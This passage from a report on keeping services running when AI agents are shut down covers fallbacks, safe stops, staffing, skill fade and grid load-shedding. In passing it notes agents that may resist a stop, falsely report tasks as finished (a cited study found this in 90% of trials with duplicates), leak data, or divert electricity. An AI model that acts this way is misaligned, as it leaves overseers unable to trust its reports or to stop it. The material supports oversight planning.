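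Programs that keep retrying can waste even the capacity that exists. In one of Pandey and Singh's tests, 100 conversations switched together to a Google service that accepted 15 requests a minute. Each program that met a refusal tried again exactly two seconds later, at the same moment as the others. The flood never let the limit reset, and eventually the routing software crashed. Pandey and Singh fixed this by making each program wait

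min(30, 2ⁿ + u) seconds

where n is the number of attempts it has already repeated and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The waits grow longer, and the random part keeps the programs from returning in step. This prevents the crash but adds no capacity. At 15 requests a minute, 100 conversations still need almost seven minutes to get one answer each.

### Setting the minimum service

A minimum service is the lowest level of output at which an operation still prevents serious harm to those it serves. Perez gives triaging patients, authorising payments and maintaining water supplies as examples, and would let each sector set its own level. To find that level, a deployer can ask who would be hurt first, how soon, and how much output would prevent that harm. The deployer then has to check that its fallbacks can produce that much without AI. The figures in the three examples below are invented.

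In a hospital where agents process 240 medication orders an hour, 60 of them for doses due within four hours, the minimum service is to check those 60 and triage emergency patients as they arrive. Bills and appointment letters can wait. Fixed-rule software can compare each order with the patient's allergies, and pharmacists can check the doses if enough are on duty. The minimum rises as the shutdown goes on, because an order that could wait at noon may be urgent by evening.

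The bank from the opening section, which screens 40,000 card payments an hour, can use a fixed rule instead of approving everything or refusing whatever it can't check. Suppose 28,000 of the payments are below $50, and 30 of these are fraudulent, at an average of $30. The bank can approve them all and lose $900 an hour. It can also approve larger payments to pharmacies and petrol stations, and ask customers to confirm other large payments with a code. People can then still buy food, fuel and medicine. The bank should also limit the number of small payments on each card, since criminals will soon learn the rule.

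A water utility might use agents to run its pumps when electricity is cheap and to adjust the chlorine. The minimum service is safe water at adequate pressure, whatever the electricity costs. Without the agents, a simple controller can start the pumps when the reservoir is 40% full and stop them at 90%, while staff set the chlorine by hand and test the water. If the pumps stop too, a reservoir holding 12,000 cubic metres lasts 12 hours at a demand of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, but only eight hours in a heatwave that raises demand to 1,500.

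Software alone can't provide every minimum service. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Even after the agent is stopped, the plants take days to regain capacity. He notes that in early September 2026 a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. A utility that depends on such plants needs stored water as well as a backup controller.

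### What a safe state demands

A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system and its unfinished work cause no further harm. Operators can't safely shut down the chemical plant from the opening section just by cutting its power, because a reaction may keep producing heat after the cooling pumps stop. They might instead stop the supply of chemicals, keep cooling until the reaction dies down, and then switch off the pumps.

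Perez describes several layers of protection in plants. Operators respond to an alarm first. If that fails, an automatic system of sensors and valves moves the plant to its safe state once a reading crosses a limit. Relief valves and physical containment are the backup if this also fails. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state. An agent's program could work the same way, for instance by accepting no new tasks once it loses contact with its supervisor.

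The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways to stop a machine, and each has a rough equivalent for agents:

| Stop category | For a machine | For an agent | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power immediately | Revoke all its keys immediately | The agent is doing serious harm or may resist |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power | Accept no new tasks, finish or reverse open ones, then revoke the keys | The agent is faulty, but a short delay is tolerable |
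| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on | Finish or reverse open tasks, then wait with the keys still valid | The deployer wants a brief pause |

The choice between an immediate stop (category 0) and a wind-down (category 1) depends on whether the expected harm from the delay exceeds the savings on repairs. Suppose 500 tasks are open when the order arrives, and each task left half-done costs $40 to repair. An immediate stop costs $20,000 in repairs. A ten-minute wind-down leaves only 25 tasks half-done, which cost $1,000 to repair. The wind-down saves $19,000, so it is worthwhile if the expected harm from the extra ten minutes is below $1,900 a minute. If there is a 10% chance that the agents are leaking data at a cost of $50,000 a minute, the expected harm is $5,000 a minute and the deployer should revoke the keys at once.

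A conventional program should run the wind-down, because a faulty agent might report that it has finished when it hasn't. The program also needs a deadline after which it revokes the agents' keys, even if some tasks are still open.

A stopped system can also look safe while depending on something still running. In July 2013, as Perez recounts, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also needed its air brakes, which a running locomotive kept pressurized. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed, and the air pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

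The payments firm could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent holds back suspicious transfers by renewing a one-hour block on each. If the firm shuts the agent down, every block expires within the hour and the transfers go through. The firm should use blocks that last until a person removes them.

### Half-finished work

When an agent stops in the middle of a task, whoever takes over has to find out which steps it completed. Some steps, such as setting a customer's address, are safe to repeat, but repeating a payment step could pay an invoice twice. A bank can prevent this by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label attached to each payment request. If the same label arrives again, the bank returns the original result and doesn't pay a second time.

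*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a Microsoft study, measured how often agents duplicate their work when an error leaves it unclear whether a request went through. It covered nine models and 25,930 trials on simulated services such as billing and email. When an action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models checked first and duplicated it in 0.5% of trials. When the request was still on its way, they found no trace of it, tried again and created a duplicate in 56% of trials. Making keys available for every action cut duplicates across the trials from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a deployer can't rely on agents' reports to find duplicates.

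Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. Suppose a payment request gets no answer. Either the bank never received it, or the bank will carry it out in an hour. Until the hour is up, the two cases look identical, so anyone who would pay again in the first case will pay twice in the second. Waiting helps only if the bank guarantees a maximum delay. A clerk who takes over after a shutdown, sees no payment in the bank's records and sends another can also pay twice. To avoid this, the clerk needs to use the agent's original key before it expires.

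#### Steps that reverse earlier ones

If a task can't be finished, it may be possible to undo the steps already completed. *POLAR* (2026) traces a common method for this, the saga, to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. A saga divides a long task into steps and pairs each step with one that reverses it. If an agent has reserved a budget, placed an order and scheduled a payment, the program can cancel the payment, then cancel the order, and then release the budget.

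Some systems rely on the model to work out how to undo its own steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model becomes more likely to make mistakes as the history grows more complicated. The model may also be unavailable during a shutdown, so the deployer should store the reversing steps in conventional software.

Some agent actions can't be fully reversed. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, point out that deleting a record doesn't retract a message that has already arrived, and that the reversing step can itself fail without a clear answer. Another agent may also have already acted on the original step, for example by shipping the goods. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether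 they can be reversed fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the irreversible ones. Research on undoing agents' work is still thin. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and describe rollback as the rarest capability.

Some tasks will remain unresolved, and people will have to sort them out. Zhu and colleagues gave two AI models simulated tasks with missing answers and half-completed steps. The models verifiably completed 30 of 58 tasks with advice from a planning program, compared with nine without it. Almost half of the tasks still lacked a verified ending, even though the planner knew every possible delay in advance, which a real deployer seldom does.

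#### The order of steps and the records of them

A deployer can reduce the number of dangerous half-finished tasks by changing the order of the steps. The hospital agent in the opening section cancelled one prescription before it entered the next, so a stop between the two steps left the patient with neither. The agent could instead draft the new prescription first, and the hospital's database could then replace the old one in a single operation. Similarly, the invoice agent could mark a payment as "requested" in the ledger, and the bank's confirmation could then change the entry to "paid".

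Whoever takes over also needs records that the agent couldn't change or delete. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them. For unfinished work, the most useful record is a log where the program writes down each action and its key before acting. If the program writes the entry only afterwards, the log will lack the step that the shutdown interrupted.

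#### Delays before irreversible actions

Perez also proposes delaying the irreversible effect of an instruction, such as by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping a deleted file recoverable. *Cordon* (2026) applies the same idea to whole tasks by holding back an agent's outside actions until a check has approved them. If the payments firm sends 200 transfers an hour and holds each for two hours, a shutdown leaves about 400 unsettled transfers that staff can still inspect and cancel.

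The drawback is that every transfer arrives two hours late. Perez would therefore limit delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, and make exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous, as it could be for an urgent prescription. The firm must also decide what happens to a transfer that nobody checks within two hours. If the system releases it automatically, a shutdown on Friday evening may change nothing, but if the system cancels it, a shop's employees may not get their wages. The firm could release transfers to accounts it has paid before and keep holding those to new ones.

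### How fallbacks fail and what a test must show

A fallback that exists only on paper may have stopped working long ago. Passwords expire, forms change, and the people who knew the old software leave. A test can look for each common failure separately:

| How the fallback fails | What a test must show |
|---|---|
| Nobody has used it since the agents took over | Staff reach the minimum service within the time limit |
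| The data it needs are missing | It works with only the records that would survive the shutdown |
| It depends on the same hidden supplier | It works when the supplier's model is off too |
| It is too slow | It can handle the busiest hour |
| It gives wrong results that look right | Its results match known answers |
| Unfinished tasks disappear | Somebody can account for every task that was open |

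The payments firm's identity-check service, which runs on the same model as the firm's agents, is a case of the hidden supplier.

A deployer that tests with only a handful of tasks would miss faults that appear when many conversations run at once. Pandey and Singh's first version worked almost perfectly with five conversations at a time, but with 100 it kept the right context in only about 28% of cases because it had begun to mix up different people's conversations. In a real service, this might have sent one customer's details to another.

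Checking that the fallback responds is not enough either. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) notes that a model can produce false statements while the server reports success, so a monitor that checks only the server's status will miss these errors. The payments firm could test its backup rules on 1,000 old payments, including 50 known frauds. If the rules approve 40 of the frauds, the backup has failed, even if it processed every payment on time.

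## Keeping staff who can take over the work

Backup software leaves some decisions to people. An organisation that relies on people to make them has to know how many it needs, where they would come from, and whether they can still do the work.

### How many people the work takes

Suppose the invented payments firm has grown, and its agents now review 100,000 flagged payments a day. The number of workers needed in their place is

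W = m × D / q

where D is the number of tasks a day, m is the share that people must complete, and q is the number one worker can complete in a day. A trained worker can review 50 payments in an eight-hour shift, so replacing the agents fully would take 2,000 workers. The firm has set its minimum service at 30% of flagged payments, which takes 600 workers. It employs 200, enough for 10%.

W counts only the people at work on a given day. If everyone works five days in seven and a tenth are ill or on holiday, the firm needs about 933 people on its list to have 600 at work. If people who are out of practice manage only 35 payments a day, W rises from 600 to 857.

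If the firm calls in all 200 employees for the first shift, it can maintain its minimum service for eight hours. The minimum is 1,250 payments an hour around the clock, which is exactly as many as 200 people working at once can review. Those employees then need to sleep, so the firm needs 400 other people for the next two shifts.

Before looking for those 400 people, the firm should check how much of the work fixed rules can do. If a rule could safely decide 20,000 of the 30,000 most urgent payments, the 200 employees could decide the rest.

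### How long the backlog lasts

If the agents are stopped for t days, staff complete c tasks a day in the meantime, and the restarted system can complete K tasks a day, then

backlog = t × (D − c)

days to clear it = backlog / (K − D)

If the agents stop for five days and only the 200 employees are at work, the backlog grows by 90,000 payments a day, to 450,000. The restarted agents can review 120,000 payments a day, 20,000 more than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes 22.5 days.

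| Workers during the stop | Payments reviewed a day | Backlog after five days | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500,000 | 25 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 450,000 | 22.5 |
| 600 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 17.5 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | None | 0 |

Tripling the staff from 200 to 600 shortens the clearing by only five days. The extra people mainly help by deciding the urgent payments on time. But the minimum service rises as a stop goes on, so 600 workers may be too few for a long stop.

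The firm should keep its 200 employees reviewing payments after the agents return, rather than send them back to their usual work that day. The backlog then shrinks by 30,000 a day and is gone in 15 days. But if the firm reviews the oldest payments first, a payment that arrives just after the restart waits almost four days, however urgent it is.

### Where the people can come from

The firm could fill the 400 missing places in several ways. The costs below are invented and assume $60,000 a year for a full-time specialist, $2,000 for an employee from another department who practises six days a year, $3,000 for a reservist such as a former employee, and $1,000 for a contractor's promise to supply a worker. In the shared pool, ten firms split the cost of 400 full-time workers equally.

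| Source | Yearly cost of 400 places | How fast they start | If many firms call at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained specialists | $24 million | Within hours | They still come |
| Cross-trained employees | $800,000 | Within hours | Their own departments may need them |
| Reservists | $1.2 million | A day or two | Some are on several firms' lists |
| Contractors | $400,000 | Several days | They may serve bigger customers first |
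| Shared pool | $2.4 million | Within hours | Each firm gets a tenth of the pool |

The last column matters most in a mass shutdown. The pool can send all 400 workers to one firm if a fault in that firm's own program stops its agents, but only 40 to each firm if the provider withdraws a model that all ten use. A pool therefore works better when its members use different providers. Firms that rely on contractors also need to check whether the contractors' staff do the work with the same agents, which may have stopped too.

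Cross-trained employees look like the best value, but only if their usual work can wait. The firm could take them from marketing rather than the customer-message team, which will be busy when its own agents stop.

### Standby pay as an insurance premium

As with other fallbacks, standby staff are worth paying for when the yearly chance of a shutdown is greater than their yearly cost divided by the loss they would prevent. Managers may object that the money is wasted if no shutdown happens, but fire insurance has the same drawback, and firms buy it when the premium is reasonable for the risk.

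Suppose the extra 400 workers would save the firm and its customers $20 million in a five-day shutdown. Cross-trained employees are then worth their cost if the yearly chance of such a shutdown is above 4%, and reservists are if it is above 6%. Specialists who only wait for a shutdown would cost more than they saved even if one happened every year, so the objection holds for them. But if they also investigate fraud and check the agents' decisions, and that work is worth 95% of their pay, the premium falls to $1.2 million and the break-even chance to 6%.

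Contractors seem cheapest, breaking even at a 2% chance of a mass shutdown. But if only a fifth of them turn up, they save about $4 million and the break-even chance rises to 10%. The shared pool would send a tenth of its workers and save $2 million, which is less than its yearly cost. It may still be worth having for failures that hit one firm at a time.

A firm that counts only its own losses will keep too few cross-trained staff. If three-quarters of the $20 million would fall on shops and their customers, cross-trained staff would save the firm only $5 million, so it will pay for them only if it thinks the yearly chance of a shutdown is above 16%. But a firm that might not survive a five-day stop has good reason to pay more than the expected loss, as people do when they insure their houses. Having staff who can take over also makes managers less reluctant to stop the agents when they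 should.

### Firms that cut staff and hired again

Some companies have already found that they let too many people go. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of hundreds of customer-service staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost, quality had suffered, and it was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut dozens of call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice system, but reversed that decision in August 2025. The staff's union said calls had been increasing.

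These two well-publicised reversals show that employers can underestimate what their staff do. They don't show how common the mistake is, and firms that cut staff without trouble rarely make the news. Both companies also still had their AI, so they could rehire at their own pace. In a March 2026 article for Information Security Buzz, Gene Moody of the software company Action1 described the harder case, in which the AI platform fails. He argued that the people who knew how the work ran before automation have already left by then, which makes recovery slower and more expensive. His argument is plausible, but he gives no data.

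The payments firm has a time limit of two hours for fraud screening. If it had dismissed all its reviewers, could recruit 50 people a week, and had to train each of them for four weeks, it would need 16 weeks to reach 600 trained reviewers.

### How skills fade

Staff who stay may also lose the ability to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, examines people who supervise automated industrial plants. Bainbridge pointed out that experienced operators may lose their skill after years of only watching a machine. Yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Their knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need time to learn what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30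 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

She also warned that the first generation of supervisors relies on skills it learned by doing the work manually, which later generations won't have. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts*, a review, cites a survey that found a similar problem among surgeons at a trauma centre hit by ransomware, an attack that locks computers until the victim pays. Junior doctors who were good with digital systems struggled to work manually, and senior surgeons had to teach them during the crisis.

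#### Pilots

Airline pilots are a good test, since autopilots have long done much of their work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away one automated system after another. Even pilots who seldom practised could still read the instruments and handle the controls fairly well. The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival and approach without a significant error. When the researchers made an altimeter give false readings, every pilot remarked on the problem, but only 11 checked the reading against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

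The sample was small, and nobody had tested the pilots before they relied on automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. It does suggest which skills to worry about. A clerk who hasn't reviewed a payment for two years may remember which buttons to press but still misjudge the case.

Physical skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who may land only two or three times a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. These results are compatible with the simulator study, which counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. For a list of reservists, the date when someone last did the work is therefore more useful than their years of service.

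#### Doctors who use AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers the examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

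The study wasn't a randomised comparison of the two periods, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that people with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase in colonoscopies mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the groups could have differed in other ways. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, but something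 besides lost skill may have lowered the rates both with and without the software.

Later results are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients beforehand and 27.2% afterwards, but the difference could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, which wasn't a significant change either after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The study can't rule out a modest loss, because it relied on doctors' own estimates of polyp size and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. *Long-term impact of computer-aided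 adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years and found that detection without AI didn't decline there either.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the findings conflict because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. On this explanation, the loss may come from a habit of relying on the software, which wears off once the software is gone. If so, staff would perform worst just after a shutdown and then recover, which is another reason to keep the first day's work to the minimum service.

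None of these studies covers the situation that worries deployers most, where a clerk, for example, hands all the work to agents for two years. The Polish and Japanese doctors did about half of their examinations without AI, and the Norwegians used it for only about 70 to 310 examinations each. Such a clerk is more like the pilots, none of whom still practised navigating without the computer.

#### Keeping in practice

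Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or to give them a simulator. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend regular practice for medical staff with the AI off, and separate checks of how well they perform with and without it. At the payments firm, each of the 200 reviewers could decide five payments a day before seeing the agent's answer. This would take each reviewer about 48 minutes a day, and the firm could also check the agents' answers against the reviewers' decisions.

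People will avoid practising if their mistakes count against them. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of about two dozen airlines in which respondents said pilots were reluctant to fly by hand because monitoring systems might flag their deviations. The firm should use practice results to decide who needs training, but keep those results out of pay reviews.

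### What hospitals achieve without their computers

Hospitals have to treat patients even when their computers fail, so many keep paper forms and offline copies of records for downtime. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an unplanned eight-hour failure at a large intensive-care unit in London. Staff could read an offline copy of patients' charts on any networked computer, or print it from designated backup computers if the whole network was down. The unit switched to paper and kept working. But the network failed only in places, and the hospital had no general plan, so it took longer to find out what had broken. An agent that still answers some requests could cause the same confusion, which is a reason to decide in advance who declares that the fallback has begun.

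Manual work is usually slower. During downtime, test results took 62% longer at two US hospitals, and the median stay in a Swedish emergency department grew by 76 minutes. Manual work can also be dangerous. Davis, in *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*, reports that staff at a large US health system filed 76 incident reports related to downtime in three years. About half concerned the laboratory and 14.5% medication. The biggest difficulty was identifying patients. In nearly half of the incidents, either the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff didn't follow it.

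The laboratory's share suggests that handovers between departments need particular attention. A nurse can write down a blood pressure without a computer, but a blood sample is useless if the laboratory can't tell whose it is. Similarly, the payments firm's reviewers may record good decisions on paper that never reach the people who release the money, and a drill that tests only one team won't reveal either problem.

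Longer failures do more harm. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 316 harms to patients from 59 studies and from Reddit posts. Some patients were at risk because they needed urgent treatment, as after a stroke. Others, including cancer patients, depended on digital equipment and could deteriorate quickly. More than half of the reports came from Reddit, and nobody counted the patients who came through safely, so the collection can't show how often downtime harms people. Cyberattacks also disable telephones and medical equipment that would keep working during a shutdown of AI agents. The collection is most useful for deciding which patients staff should help first.

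An outage also leaves staff with extra work after the computers return. In 2020 ransomware hit a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network, and the hospital had to be disconnected to protect the others. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* says that radiologists wrote their reports on paper and stored images on discs. Afterwards staff had to add the images to each patient's record and dictate the reports again. If the payments firm's 200 employees review 50,000 payments by hand in five days, and each payment takes two minutes to enter later, that adds about 1,670 hours of work, or roughly one more day for all of them.

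### Work that is too fast for people

For some tasks, no number of people would be enough. Hiring more reviewers lets the firm review more payments an hour, but it doesn't make each review any faster. If a review takes almost ten minutes, a customer at a till will have left before it is finished. A person would also be too slow to replace an agent that blocks intruders from a network within seconds.

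Bainbridge argued that failures which unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, the process shouldn't be built. For AI agents, the automatic response could be a fixed rule that approves small purchases, or a firewall that cuts off suspicious connections. If no such fallback exists and a stop would be catastrophic, the deployer shouldn't give the task to agents.

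Even with an automatic response, the firm needs people who understand fraud to change the fixed rule once criminals have learned it. That may take five specialists instead of 600 reviewers, but the firm can't hire them within a few hours.

### Running a drill

The earlier planned outage, which tested the firm's map, lasted 45 minutes. A staffing drill has to be longer because the shortage of people begins after the first shift. The payments firm could run one for 24 hours once a year. Staff would decide on the most urgent 30% of flagged payments, using only the records and tools they would have in a real shutdown. The agents would keep running, hidden from the staff. If a payment was about to miss its deadline, the firm would use the agents' answer to protect the customer and count the case as a failure.

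The firm should set the pass mark before the drill, or managers will be tempted to accept whatever happens.

| What the firm measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Reviewers at work on the first shift | 200 within two hours |
| Reviewers at work on the next two shifts | 200 at each handover |
| Output | 1,250 payments an hour, including the last hour of each shift |
| Known frauds hidden among the payments | At least 90 of 100 caught |
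| Honest payments wrongly refused | No more than 5% |
| Handover to other teams | Every decision carried out and recorded by the next evening |

Hiding more frauds in the test makes a team that falls short of the pass mark on average less likely to pass by luck. If the pass mark is 90%, a team that catches 80% of frauds on average has a 38% chance of passing with ten hidden frauds and a less than 1% chance with 100.

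The firm should also count large frauds separately, because a good total can hide serious misses. For example, the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that doctors in the Japanese study found more cancers and large growths without AI than with it. It suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths.

An announced drill shows whether people can do the work, but not whether they would turn up. The firm can test that by calling its reservists on a random evening and asking who could start within eight hours. If 80% could, it needs 250 reservists for every 200 places.

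If the drill fails, the firm should use the measured result in its plans. For example, if the reviewers manage only 900 payments an hour, the firm can sustain 21.6% of its normal work instead of 30%. Its shutdown cost estimate should use the lower figure until a later drill shows an improvement.

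## Shutting down in stages, as power grids cut demand

A deployer whose fallbacks and staff can cover only part of the agents' work may do better to stop some agents and leave the rest running. Electricity companies do something similar when power runs short. They use load-shedding, deliberately cutting off some users to keep the rest of the grid working.

### How load-shedding works

The large generators on a grid spin in step with one another. In North America they produce current that alternates 60 times a second, a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz). A grid stores very little electricity, so when users draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes out of the motion of the spinning machines. The machines slow down and the frequency falls. If nothing else responds, it falls each second by about

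60 × shortage / (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)

During the Texas power crisis of February 2021, the stored energy was at least 254 gigawatt-seconds, according to the official US inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). At that level, suddenly losing one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would lower the frequency by 0.12 Hz a second, taking it from 60 Hz to 59.3 Hz in about six seconds. Other plants normally halt the fall by raising their output, but they can only do this if they have spare capacity.

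Low frequency can damage generators, so they disconnect to protect themselves. Each one that does so makes the shortage worse, and the whole grid can go dark. Texas has several defences against this, set at different frequencies:

| Frequency | What happens in Texas |
|---|---|
| 59.7 Hz | Users that serve as a reserve disconnect automatically |
| 59.4 Hz | Generators may start to disconnect after nine minutes |
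| 59.3 Hz | Relays cut off at least 5% of demand |
| 58.9 Hz | Relays bring the total to at least 15% |
| 58.5 Hz | Relays bring the total to at least 25% |

A relay measures the grid's frequency locally and opens a switch without waiting for an order, typically within half a second. Local electricity companies have to spread the users connected to relays across the state so that no single area loses too much power.

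When a shortage grows more slowly, people can order the cuts. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, sets the total amount to cut, and the local companies decide which circuits to switch off. In a rotating cut, they restore those circuits after a while and switch off others, so that customers share the outages and each one is short.

The companies exempt circuits that serve hospitals, police and fire stations, waterworks, or people who need life-sustaining equipment at home. Some users, such as gas pipelines, get this protection only if they ask for it. Every exemption leaves fewer circuits to share the cuts. If operators must cut a share s of demand, hold back a share a for the relays and exempt a share k, each remaining circuit is off for

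s / (1 − a − k)

of the time. Suppose a is 25%, as in Texas, and k is also 25%. A 10% cut then leaves each remaining circuit without power for a fifth of the time. A 28% cut leaves it without power for 56% of the time, and at 50% no rotation is possible.

### Texas in February 2021

In the early hours of February 15, 2021, Texas power plants were failing in extreme cold while people needed electricity for heating. ERCOT's operators ordered cuts by hand:

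| Time | New cut | Total cut | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 59.94 Hz |
| 1:45 a.m. | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 59.82 Hz |
| 1:50 a.m. | 3,000 MW | 5,000 MW | 59.50 Hz |
| 1:55 a.m. | 3,500 MW | 8,500 MW | 59.31 Hz |
| 2:00 a.m. | 2,000 MW | 10,500 MW | Above 59.69 Hz and rising |

The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, plants supplying about 17,000 MW, more than a quarter of the state's output at the time, would have disconnected, which might have blacked out the entire Texas grid. The cuts prevented this, but the early ones were too small to keep up with the plant failures, and the operators caught up only by ordering much larger ones.

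The cuts reached 20,000 MW that evening and went on for nearly three days. The local companies couldn't rotate cuts that large properly, because they also had to spare the exempt circuits and those on relays. They eventually switched off some of the relay circuits too, which would have weakened the automatic defence if the frequency had plunged again. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, though this was partly due to storm damage. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia or carbon monoxide poisoning.

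The cuts also worsened the shortage they were meant to relieve. Many Texas power plants burn natural gas, and the wells and processing plants that supply it need electricity. Most of the gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed weren't protected from the cuts. The local companies chose which circuits to cut, and ERCOT hadn't foreseen that they would cut off part of the power plants' fuel supply.

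It is unclear how much the power cuts reduced gas production. Loss of power accounted for 23.5% of the fall in production over the whole event, but that figure includes outages from power lines brought down by the weather. Freezing equipment and other direct effects of the weather accounted for 58%. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel problems, 60% already had them before the first cut. The cuts therefore made an existing shortage worse.

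A deployer that stops agents in stages can make the same mistake. For example, a bank might decide to stop its customer-message agents because they have outside access and seem unimportant. If those agents also send the codes customers use to confirm large payments, stopping them would make the bank's fallback for fraud screening fail. Before deciding what to cut, the bank should run the blast-radius calculation for each group of agents it might stop, including everything the remaining agents and the fallbacks need.

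Exemptions also need limits. FERC and NERC recommend protecting gas facilities whose loss would harm power plants, but warn against protecting too many. Each exemption for AI agents leaves a possible source of harm running, and every department will have reasons to call its own agents essential.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power even though their load-shedding worked as designed. High voltage triggered protective equipment that disconnected power plants, and each disconnection raised the voltage further. This happened partly because many of the plants had been absorbing reactive power, a component of alternating current that operators use to control voltage, and partly because power lines absorb less reactive power when they carry less electricity.

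The loss of so many plants also created a power shortage, so the frequency fell. Relays in both countries began to cut off users at 12:33:19, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, and within five seconds the grid had collapsed. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that the cuts couldn't save the grid because users absorb reactive power too, so cutting them off tended to raise the voltage and drive more plants offline. The cascade took less than 90 seconds and cut power to about 55 million people.

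The official inquiries agree that load-shedding couldn't have stopped this kind of failure. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, attributes load-shedding's failure to excess voltage and recommends updating emergency plans to deal with rapid voltage changes. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), concluded that its defences activated as planned but couldn't contain such an incident. According to Enlit, the Spanish government's inquiry found that load-shedding may even have added to the surge. But the cascade was well under way before load-shedding began, so load-shedding can't have started it.

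The Government of Spain (2025) said that earlier action against the high voltage could have kept the grid from reaching the point of no return. Half an hour before the blackout, operators were dealing with swings in power and voltage across the grid. Their measures damped the swings but raised the voltage. They then ordered another plant to start up and help lower it, but that plant needed an hour and a half to start.

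Staged cuts for agents can fail in the same way if they don't address the fault. Suppose the payments firm's agents are sending customers' data to an outsider. Halving the number of payments they handle won't help if a single request can copy the whole database. It could make things worse if the firm moves the remaining work to fewer agents and gives each one wider access.

### Six stages for agents

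A deployer can restrict its agents in up to five stages before the sixth, a full shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, also provides for graduated measures.

| Stage | What the deployer does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Limits how many actions the agents take an hour, or how much money each can move | The same harm, more slowly |
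| Remove risky permissions | Revokes the keys for certain actions, such as paying new accounts | Harm through the remaining tools |
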